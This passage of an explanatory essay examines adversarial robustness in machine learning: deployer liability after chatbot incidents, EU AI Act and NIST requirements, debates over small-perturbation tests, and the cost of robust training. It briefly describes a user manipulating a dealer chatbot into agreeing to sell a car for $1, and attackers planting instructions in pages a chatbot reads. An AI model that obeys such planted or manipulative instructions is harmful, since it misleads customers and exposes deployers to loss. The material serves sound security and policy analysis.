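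None of these studies isolates the effect of manipulated outputs. Researchers could do so by showing participants the same offensive answer, telling some that a user had tricked the chatbot and others that the user had asked an innocent question, and comparing how many would still buy from the company. If customers blamed the user for the trick, the company would have less need for robustness.

### When a deployer is liable

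Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

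The person who bargained for the $1 Chevrolet would struggle to prove reasonable reliance, because nobody who has just told a chatbot to agree with everything can sensibly believe that it has sold them a car. Business Insider's reporter noted that the offer was not legally binding, though The Autopian thought that no dealer would want to fight over it in court. Under this kind of law, honest customers who receive wrong answers pose a greater legal risk than pranksters. Manipulation is more serious when it harms someone other than the manipulator, such as a customer who receives false information because an attacker planted instructions in a page the chatbot reads.

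The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party, such as a hacker, exploits the defect. If a stranger altered road signs and made a car crash, the carmaker could therefore be liable, provided the court considered the car's weakness a defect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

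### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their technical defences must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, attacks on confidentiality, and adversarial examples, which the Act defines as inputs designed to make a model err. This definition matches the broad one because it sets no limit on the size of a perturbation.

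The Act uses terms differently from machine-learning researchers. It puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which is closer to what researchers call natural robustness. It also accepts backup systems as a way to achieve this resilience. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect the legal terms to the technical ones, so that people who write standards know what to measure.

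Article 15 calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, and these must suit the circumstances and the risks. It does not require a robust model as such, so a provider might comply by limiting what users can submit, watching for suspicious patterns and sending doubtful cases to a person. This flexibility is sensible, given how much robust training can reduce accuracy, but it leaves providers unsure how much protection is enough. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for what is appropriate and criteria for adjusting controls to the level of risk.

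This law excludes many systems it could usefully cover. An ordinary customer-service chatbot or spam filter is not a high-risk system, the Act's category for credit assessment excludes fraud detection, and the whole Act exempts military systems. Article 15 would probably not have applied to Tay or to the chatbots used by the Chevrolet dealer and Air Canada. The duties for high-risk systems have also yet to take effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

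Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

The 2025 edition of AI 100-2, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. It covers predictive models such as classifiers separately from generative ones such as chatbots, and describes known defences and their limits. Buyers and suppliers can use its terms in contracts to specify protection against, say, indirect prompt injection instead of a vague "secure AI". Companies don't have to follow the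 report, but a court might one day treat it as evidence of what a careful company should have known.

### Real protection or a passed test

Rules that require evidence of testing may reward paperwork. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests yes-or-no checks, including whether the provider has completed and recorded reports on robustness tests under difficult conditions. Taken by itself, this check would let a provider answer "yes" even if the report described a complete failure. A checklist is still useful for exposing providers who have tested nothing, but it cannot distinguish good protection from bad.

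A required score would be harder to meet with paperwork, but providers could more easily meet it with a narrow defence that works only against the tested attacks. Suppose a regulator publishes 1,000 hostile prompts and requires chatbots to resist 95% of them. One provider trains its chatbot on the list and reaches 99%, but an expert with a new prompt breaks it in ten minutes. Another chatbot scores only 94%, but the same expert needs two days to break it. The regulator would approve the first chatbot and reject the second, even though the first is easier to break. The broken defences for image classifiers also did well only against existing attacks.

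Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, so the choice of measure is still partly open. A better measure would be how much work an attack takes. Independent testers could receive a fixed number of hours and full information about the defences, use attacks the provider has not seen, and report how often they succeed and how long the first success takes. The results would depend on the testers' skill, which would make systems harder to compare, and good testers are expensive. But the results would be more relevant to a real attack than a score on a public list.

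Regulators could also measure what happens after an attack succeeds. They could stage one without warning and record how soon the deployer notices, how soon it stops the attack and how much damage the model can do in the meantime. Fullpath would have done fairly well on such a test, despite supplying a chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. Article 15 lists detection and response alongside prevention, so such a test would fit its wording.

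The choice of measure also affects what buyers learn. Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system's instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, but it mentions metrics only for accuracy. If a provider gives up two percentage points of accuracy to make its model harder to manipulate, buyers will see the lower accuracy figure but may find only a general description of the added robustness.

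## The objection that small perturbations are the wrong test

Buyers looking for a robustness figure for an image classifier will most likely find its accuracy under small perturbations, often with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this figure has little to do with security. They found that more than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random image from the test data, may change it by a limited amount, measured in an ℓp norm, and wins if the model misclassifies it. The papers presented their defences as security work but rarely discussed a system that needed protecting, and Gilmer and colleagues knew of no paper that had used these rules to secure a real system.

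Under the rules, someone else chooses the attacker's starting image, and the attacker must keep the change small. Gilmer and colleagues therefore asked which real attackers face those limits.

### Five kinds of attacker

Their answer sorts attackers by what they are free to submit, from the most constrained to the least.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with a change that no person could detect | None found |
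| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Command to a voice assistant, hidden in an advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular content or payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

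A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that compares streams with copyrighted video. The pirate can't switch to a different match, and viewers must still be able to enjoy this one. But the viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate visible changes. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person has the same constraint, because the pictures must still clearly show that person.

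An attacker who targets a voice assistant wants it to unlock a security system or buy something. The recording they play only has to sound innocent, and even that matters only if someone is there to hear it and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. Researchers had already made commands that sound like unintelligible noise and others that were 99% similar to an ordinary recording. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious a listener would find the second kind than a brief burst of noise.

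Spammers can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and malware authors can write any program that does the damage. Some viruses encrypt their payload and randomise the code that decrypts it. Two earlier papers had tested malware detectors against attackers who started from a random malicious file and could change only a few of the features the detector uses. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would accept either restriction. A thief who steals a phone with face unlock has even more freedom, since no one is watching and the thief can hold anything up to the camera.

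"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no compelling case of an attacker who needs a change that nobody could detect. The paper accepts that subtlety often helps, because it makes an attack easier to deny and slower to discover. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from another image.

The examples in other papers, including the altered stop sign, were no more convincing as reasons to test small perturbations. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets could design a licence plate that software misreads, but the photograph would then go to a human reviewer. A clear spray that overexposes the plate stops the reviewer from reading it too. An intruder who has to pass both a face-recognition camera and a guard would do better with a good mask than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

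Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and a realistic attacker who needs small perturbations might still be found. Medical scan fraud comes close, since a clinic that alters a patient's scan wants it to look normal to an auditor. But the auditor has never seen the original, so the altered scan only has to pass for a real one. Even this attacker therefore belongs in the non-suspicious category.

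### What a norm leaves out

Even if an attacker did need a change nobody could see, an ℓp norm would poorly describe what that attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel. People would hardly notice the shift, but for most images it is a large perturbation in any ℓp norm.

Shifting an image by one pixel can change it by a large amount in norm. For example, suppose a 100 by 100 pixel image is filled with black and white vertical stripes, each five pixels wide, and the pattern continues beyond the frame. Moving the pattern sideways by one pixel flips one column in each of the 20 stripes between black and white, which changes 2,000 pixels. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. Its ℓ2 norm is √2,000, or about 45, compared with 3 for changing every pixel by 0.03.

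Very different changes can also have the same norm. Brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.03 has an ℓ2 norm of 3, and so does turning nine neighbouring black pixels white. Few people would notice the brightening, but a white dot on a black background is obvious.

Raising the limit does not solve the problem, because it allows some harmless changes, such as the shifted stripes, but also changes that turn the picture into something else, where a model would be wrong to keep its answer. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely, which no calculation on pixels can account for.

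### When an ordinary mistake is enough

An attacker who can choose the starting image might not need a perturbation at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a model misclassifies only 0.1% of ordinary inputs and the attacker submits 1,000 independently chosen ones, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If a defence against small perturbations raised the ordinary error rate to 0.5%, the same attacker would succeed more than 99% of the time. Many of the defences they surveyed did raise the ordinary error rate, making models easier to attack this way.

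The calculation assumes that every try is a new input. Sending the same photograph a thousand times achieves nothing, and similar photographs tend to fail or pass together, so the pirate with only one boxing match can't use this method. A deployer can also limit the number of tries. If a website closes an account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance against the model with 0.1% error falls from 63% to 2%, as long as new accounts are hard to open.

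People with no apparent expertise have attacked a model this way for fun. A smartphone app called Not Hotdog sorted pictures into hot dogs and everything else, and users tweeted pictures that it got wrong. Some were staged, like a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, but others showed a granola bar or a traffic cone. None of the users needed to know anything about the model's design or training data.

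Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, dissents from his colleagues on this point in the paper itself. They argue that a model which makes more mistakes should only be easier to attack. He replies that for security, the number of mistakes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method searches only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but nearly every undefended model makes mistakes there. If a model has a 0.1% error rate, an attacker who submits random photographs needs 1,000 tries on average to find a mistake, while an attacker who knows the gradient may need only one.

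Both arguments can be right, because they concern different attackers. The test set attack suits an unskilled attacker with unlimited tries, while the gradient attack suits a skilled attacker with few. A deployer who knows which attacker to expect can tell which error rate to reduce. A low error rate on ordinary inputs does not protect against the skilled attacker. On one artificial dataset that Gilmer and colleagues describe, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one random input in 100 million.

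### Why defenders keep the test

Mangal and colleagues defend research on small perturbations and argue that the test is still worth having, but they accept several criticisms of it. They agree that the usual threat model is too weak, because real attackers don't keep to the limit on perturbation size, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker control over every pixel, which many real attackers lack. They also describe the practical impact of the research as unclear and say that few organisations have adopted certified defences.

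Part of that case, as Carlini and colleagues also argue, is that small perturbations are a minimum requirement. If an attacker may make any change that preserves the content of an image, tiny changes are among the options. Let S be the set of small perturbations and T a broader set that contains it. The attacker who can use T has every option in S and more, so

robust accuracy under T ≤ robust accuracy under S.

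If an attacker can make any small perturbation, a model that fails under small perturbations will also fail against that attacker. But some attackers can't make them all. Changing every byte of a program slightly would usually stop it from working, so a malware author can't use most small perturbations. A malware detector could therefore fail the test badly and still catch every file that does any harm.

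The inequality also doesn't mean that doing better under small perturbations makes a model more secure. If a broader attack already reduces a model's accuracy to zero, raising its accuracy under small perturbations from 0% to 70% doesn't make the attacker's task any harder. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem in their 2014 paper. An image very close to a labelled one could safely keep its label, so nobody had to label the altered images by hand. The three hoped that whatever solved the toy problem would also work on harder ones. By 2018, the best solutions trained directly on the measure itself and did not seem to work elsewhere.

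Mangal and colleagues also favor keeping the test because it uses a quantity that developers can measure and prove things about. Nobody has a formula for "looks the same to a person". A norm is a crude substitute, but an attacker can't fool it. A developer could instead train a second model to judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both that model and the classifier, making any proof that relied on the second model worthless.

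One kind of certificate works by limiting how quickly a model's scores can change. Suppose that a model's score for "cat" leads its score for every other category by 3, and that moving the image by a distance of 1 in the ℓ2 norm can never change that lead by more than 6. An attacker must then move the image by at least 0.5 to change the answer. In general, the answer is safe within a distance of

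Δ / K,

where Δ is the lead and K is the fastest rate at which it can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. The developer can calculate K in advance, so checking an image in use takes a single division. Exact methods that examine a finished network are far slower. Mangal and colleagues cite one case in which they took up to five minutes an image on a small network and still settled no more than 80% of the images.

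The fast method needs a tight value for K, which is hard to get. In a deep network, developers usually multiply together a limit for each layer, so small overestimates compound. If each of 20 layers has a limit that is 10% too high, the product is too high by a factor of 1.1^20, or about 6.7, and the certificate covers only 15% of the distance it could. Mangal and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a network from the start so that its limits are easy to calculate accurately.

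A certificate computed at the moment of use can also show that no change of at most ε to the input altered the system's answer, whatever method the attacker used. Tests on old attacks cannot show this. Suppose the system receives an image x and proves that every image within ε of x would get the same answer. If an attacker made x by changing an original image by at most ε, then the original lies within ε of x and must get the same answer. But an attacker may be able to make the proof fail on purpose, and a system that refuses to answer without a proof will then turn away legitimate users.

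The guarantee covers only changes within the limit, and the limits are small. Mangal and colleagues illustrate recent progress with certificates for an ℓ2 limit of 36/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, from 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. An attacker who spread the permitted change evenly over them could alter each by 36/√3,072, or 0.65 of a step on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too small for a digital image to store. The attacker could instead change a single value by 36 steps, but shifting the picture sideways by one pixel would usually exceed the limit many times over.

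The last reply is that studying small perturbations reveals how models work. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, used them to show that networks learn patterns people can't see. Gilmer and colleagues accept this reply, but suggest that researchers present such work as machine learning research rather than security research. Goodfellow adds that this basic research may have security uses later. The reply is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't give the operator of a spam filter a reason to accept a less accurate model.

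How useful the test is to a deployer therefore depends on whether protection against small perturbations carries over to other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which it did. They also point out that developers can reuse the methods for other changes, for example by limiting the angle of a rotation as they would limit a change in brightness.

### From one norm to another

Gilmer and colleagues ran a quick experiment on the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it at its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They let the attacker freely change any background pixel more than two pixels from the pen strokes. The digits were still easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another version, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the network. The network made a mistake after a median of six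 tries.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows that one kind of robustness can rule out another. It uses an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which is either +1 or −1 and usually matches the class. It also has many weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean with the same sign as the class.

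Suppose 10,000 weak features each average 0.02 in the direction of the correct class. Their sum averages 200 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can move the sum by 400, which makes its sign wrong about 98% of the time, but can't turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. An ℓ1 attacker whose changes may total 2 can reverse the strong feature but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker but not the ℓ1 attacker, while one that relies on the sum resists only the ℓ1 attacker. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error across the two attacks below 50%, which is the error rate of always giving the same answer.

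Real images are more complex, and Tramèr and Boneh say such simple examples don't prove the conflict is inevitable in practice. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 4/255, an ℓ1 attack, and an attack that rotates the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images. In the last two columns, the attacker may use whichever of two attacks works on each image.

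| Attack used in training | ℓ∞ only | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| Both attacks in the column heading | – | 61.1% | 65.7% |

A developer who tested the ℓ∞ network only against the attack used in its training would report 71.0% accuracy, but an attacker who could also rotate the picture would reduce that to 8.7%. Training against ℓ1 attacks, however, protected against ℓ∞ attacks much better than the reverse. The choice of norm in training therefore matters a great deal, and ℓ∞, the most popular choice, did badly in these tests.

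Training on both attacks recovered most of the loss but somewhat reduced accuracy against each one alone. This approach also depends on the developer having thought of every attack, and computing time grows with each one added. It doesn't cover mixtures either. When the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with fainter noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) proves that in one simple setting, no linear classifier can achieve worthwhile robustness to such combinations.

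On handwritten digits, networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together seemed to resist the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks until Tramèr and Boneh tried methods that don't use gradients, which cut accuracy to about 50%. The networks had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which removes faint noise from a mostly black image but also leaves an attacker with no gradient to follow. Faulty gradients had made earlier defences seem robust too, but here adversarial training itself produced the faulty gradients.

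Newer work has narrowed the gap between robustness in one norm and robustness in others, but has not closed it. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard under several norms. Their average robustness across the norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than their ℓ∞ score, and their robustness under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Attacks in the ℓ1 norm were consistently the most damaging to models trained on ℓ∞. The size of these drops depends partly on the perturbation limit chosen for each norm, because there is no fixed conversion that gives the ℓ1 limit equivalent to 8/255 in ℓ∞. A smaller ℓ1 limit would have given the same models higher ℓ1 scores.

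*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) trains a model made of several specialised networks and sends each input to the ones that suit it. It counts an image as a success only if the model withstands ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on it. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, its best model scores 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84% for two rival methods. The model's accuracy on unattacked images from that set is 73.58%. On CIFAR-100 it scores 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for the rivals. The same model withstands the ℓ1 attack on 28.40% of the CIFAR-100 images, but on about a third of those it fails against at least one of the other two attacks.

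### Attacks that the developer did not foresee

All these experiments with norms still allow the developer to know what is coming. Gilmer and colleagues suggested a stricter test, in which researchers hold back some kinds of change during training and use them only to evaluate the finished model. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built one for photographs. Besides an ℓ1 attack, they used five that no norm on the pixels describes well:

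- warping the image as if someone had printed it on rubber;
- changing the compressed JPEG version of the image instead of its pixels;
- adding fog;
- adding snow;
- covering the image with a wavy texture known as Gabor noise.

An optimiser set the details of each attack to cause a particular error. Random fog and snow barely affected the classifiers, but lighter snow fooled them when the optimiser had set the intensity and direction of the flakes.

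To compare attacks of different kinds, Kang and colleagues ran each at six strengths and divided the model's accuracy by that of a reference model trained against the same attack. If a₁ to a₆ are the model's accuracies and r₁ to r₆ those of the reference model, the score is

100 × (a₁ + … + a₆) / (r₁ + … + r₆).

A model that averages 20% accuracy where the reference averages 50% scores 40. Scoring relative to the reference largely avoids the problem of comparing perturbation sizes across norms, because each attack's difficulty is measured by how well a model prepared for it can resist it. A score of 50 therefore means that the model averages half the reference's accuracy, not that it is right half the time.

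| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, limits 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

The limits are in steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale. The ℓ2 limit of 2,400 allows an average change of only about six steps per colour value, because each image has about 150,000 of them.

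These results partly support both sides. Training against faint ℓ∞ noise tripled the score against attacks that look nothing like it, which supports Mangal and colleagues' claim that small perturbations are a useful foundation. But the gain stopped growing at a limit of 4 and then shrank. Between limits of 8 and 32, the score against ℓ∞ rose from 82.6 to 88.1, while the mean score against unforeseen attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8. A developer who checked only the ℓ∞ score, the standard measure, would have chosen a model that was worse against unforeseen attacks. Training on ℓ2 did better, and adding ℓ∞ training to it hardly helped, though it took twice as much computing.

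All of these scores are also well below those of models trained on the attack they faced, and those models scored above 80 and often above 90. The six attacks are only a sample that researchers invented, and a real attacker may think of another.

Some methods gave protection without adversarial training. AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of each training photograph, raised one ordinary network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. Training a different network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both scores are far below 50.7, but a deployer who expects clumsy attackers might reasonably prefer these methods.

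### Fog, blur and new cameras

The weather attacks give mixed evidence on whether adversarial training helps with changes that nobody intended. Training on ℓ2 perturbations substantially improved the scores of Kang and colleagues' models against every unforeseen attack except fog. AugMix, a method designed for ordinary image corruption, raised a standard network's score from 15.8 to 28.6 against fog and from 11.9 to 24.7 against snow. Both attacks optimised simulated weather to cause errors, so these scores may understate how well the models would cope with real fog and snow.

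Researchers usually measure resistance to accidental changes with standard sets of test images that a program has blurred, darkened or otherwise damaged. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines several separately trained networks into one, reports better results than other adversarial training methods on four such sets. This comparison can help a developer choose among robust models, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary model would have done as well. Tramèr and Boneh mention earlier studies in which no single classifier was the most accurate under every kind of damage, so the conflict they found between attacks may also occur between kinds of accidental damage.

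*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests models on clean images, common corruptions and twelve attacks, four in each of three norms, to find which design choices help against changes absent from training. It warns that a gap remains between these tests and the real world. It cites Taori and colleagues (2020), who found that for models trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data. A hospital about to replace its scanner would therefore learn more from a few hundred images taken with the new machine than from any of these scores.

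## The objection that robustness costs more than it saves

A company that accepts small perturbations as a fair test may still not want a robust model, because robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs and take more computation to train. Raff and colleagues argue that for most companies these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. They advise companies to secure the whole system, where other safeguards can stop an attack or limit its damage, before trying to make the model itself hard to fool. Many companies would also struggle to build a robust model. In a survey that Raff and colleagues cite, only 6 of 28 were ready to assign staff to the work.

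### The break-even point

Raff and colleagues compare what errors cost a company with an ordinary model and with a robust one. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A on ordinary inputs, attackers send a share p of all inputs, and the robust model's accuracy is lower by z. An ordinary error costs 1 unit and a successful attack costs r units. These costs can differ greatly. For example, a bank can often recover a mistaken loan in court, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

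Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so errors cost the company an average, per input, of

(1 − p)(1 − A) + pr.

They assume that the robust model is wrong about attackers' inputs only as often as about everyone else's, which gives an average cost of

(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + pr(1 − A + z).

The robust model is therefore cheaper if

z < rpA / (1 − p + rp).

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers send 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy when r is 1, 8.7 points when r is 10, and 47.7 points when r is 100. Raff and colleagues work through only the case where r is 1, in which a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. (Their next two printed equations contain slips, a missing z and a wrong sign, but this result is correct.)

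They advise most companies against robust models, although they also say that it is unrealistic to assume an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, and that it may cost orders of magnitude more. The advice is sound for a company whose attackers are rare or do little damage, but it doesn't follow for a bank that loses a hundred times as much to a fraudster as to an ordinary error.

Robustness is worth more when the ordinary model is accurate, because the tolerable loss rises in proportion to that model's accuracy, A. An attacker can do little extra harm to a model that already gets most inputs wrong. The objectors are therefore mistaken when they say that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is inaccurate, and that the robust version would then be too inaccurate to use.

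The formula leaves out the cost of training. To include it, a company can multiply the saving per input by the number of inputs the model will handle and compare that with the extra cost of robust training. Suppose r is 1, the robust model gives up 0.5 points of accuracy, and each error costs $10. The robust model then saves 0.45 errors per 100 inputs, or 4.5 cents per input. If robust training costs an extra $100,000, it pays for itself after about 2.2 million inputs. A large bank might reach that number quickly, but a clinic that reads 20,000 scans a year would need more than a century. A company that retrains its model every quarter has to recover the cost every quarter.

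### How much accuracy robust models give up

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of accuracy is inherent in robustness, not just a result of poor training. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, accuracy falls from at least 98% to 84% when the classifier stops using the small, precise measurement that an attacker can reverse. Bunzel cites later papers arguing that better training, or a better definition of robustness, could reconcile the two goals.

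The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. On RobustBench, the average clean accuracy of ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The best undefended model improved from 87.54% to 91.00%, so the gap narrowed from about 25 points to about 14.

Robust models also stop fewer attacks than the break-even formula assumes. The most robust ImageNet model that Croce and colleagues list has 78.62% clean accuracy but only 59.68% robust accuracy, at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. If R is the robust accuracy, attacks on the robust model cost pr(1 − R) per input, and the model pays for itself only if

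r > z(1 − p) / (pR).

The table applies this formula to Bunzel's averages for robust models, assuming that attackers send 1% of inputs. The accuracy loss is relative to an undefended model with the same or a similar architecture.

| Benchmark and perturbation limit | Average accuracy loss | Average robust accuracy | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.50 points | 76.36% | 4.5 |
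| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.59 points | 53.44% | 14 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.52 points | 46.69% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17.47 points | 32.12% | 54 |

If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the average robust model saves more than it costs only in the top row. At a hundred times as much, it does so in every row. These ratios are rough, partly because Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related architecture for about half the models.

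The break-even figures also hold only if attackers use just the attacks the benchmark allows. The ℓ∞ network that Tramèr and Boneh tested classified only 8.7% of images correctly when the attacker could also rotate and shift them. At that robust accuracy, the break-even r for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 would rise from 14 to 86.

The averages include many old models, and a company would presumably choose a good one. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model, the break-even r depends on which model the company would otherwise deploy. The robust model is 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended model on RobustBench, which is 94.78% accurate, and breaks even at an r of 1.5. It is 5.8 points less accurate than the best undefended model Bunzel found, which is 99.50% accurate, and breaks even at an r of 7.8.

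Some recent systems avoid much of the loss by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, one such system, MixedNUTS, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, while the most robust single network has 75.22% and 42.66%. MixedNUTS therefore gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than 1 point of robust accuracy. The company has to run two networks instead of one, but this would be worthwhile for many uses.

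Clean accuracy can also understate what a company loses. Croce and colleagues showed that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model labelled 74.4% of images correctly in heavy simulated fog, while three ℓ∞-robust models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. They add that adversarial training helps on average across the different kinds of corruption. A company should measure z in the conditions where it will use the model, because choosing a robust model might reduce accuracy far more for a camera on a foggy coast than it does on clean images.

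### How much more robust training costs

Adversarial training takes roughly 11 times as long as ordinary training when the attack uses ten gradient steps, because the attack adds about ten passes through the network to each training step. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, which is much too high for adversarial training alone.

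In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed more than 20 adversarial training methods on the same small network. On CIFAR-10, the standard multi-step method took about 7,000 seconds, and the simplest methods with a single attack step took about 2,000. They did not time ordinary training, but it would probably have taken about 1,000 seconds, because single-step training does roughly twice the work by computing an attack and then learning from it. On that estimate, multi-step training takes about seven times as long as ordinary training.

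Faster methods can do nearly as well. The best multi-step version scored 50.49% against AutoAttack, while a single-step method called LIET scored 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. But single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly collapses during training while clean accuracy stays high, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would miss it. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

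Testing for robustness also takes computing power. The experiments in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images to save money, because making one adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes.

The extra cost can be even smaller when a company adapts an existing model. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), adding one adversarial step to the fine-tuning of models that handle images and text raised the computation to about 1.66 times the usual amount. Training time rose by a smaller proportion, with 2.5 extra hours for a model with 13 billion parameters. One step is a weak attack to train against, so these figures are a minimum, and this training does not give a model the protection of a leading robust model.

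A developer who wants the best possible score could plausibly need 100 or more times the usual training compute. Pan and Yao note that leading models on RobustBench train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate their scores. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) fits a straight line to robust accuracy against the logarithm of training compute. If that relationship holds, each further point of robust accuracy multiplies the computing bill by the same factor. A company that needs only moderate robustness can therefore save most of the money by doing without the last few points.

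### When attackers respond and other people pay

The break-even formula holds p fixed, but attackers send more inputs once they find something that works. With A at 95% and r at 1, the tolerable loss rises from 0.095 points when attackers send 0.1% of inputs to 4.75 points when they send 5%. A company that measures p before anyone has found a working attack will therefore undervalue a robust model. It will also overlook deterrence, since some attackers will give up when most of their attacks fail.

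Raff and colleagues expect the model to eventually become the easiest target as companies secure everything around it, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Whether a company can safely wait depends on how much damage the first successful attacks do.

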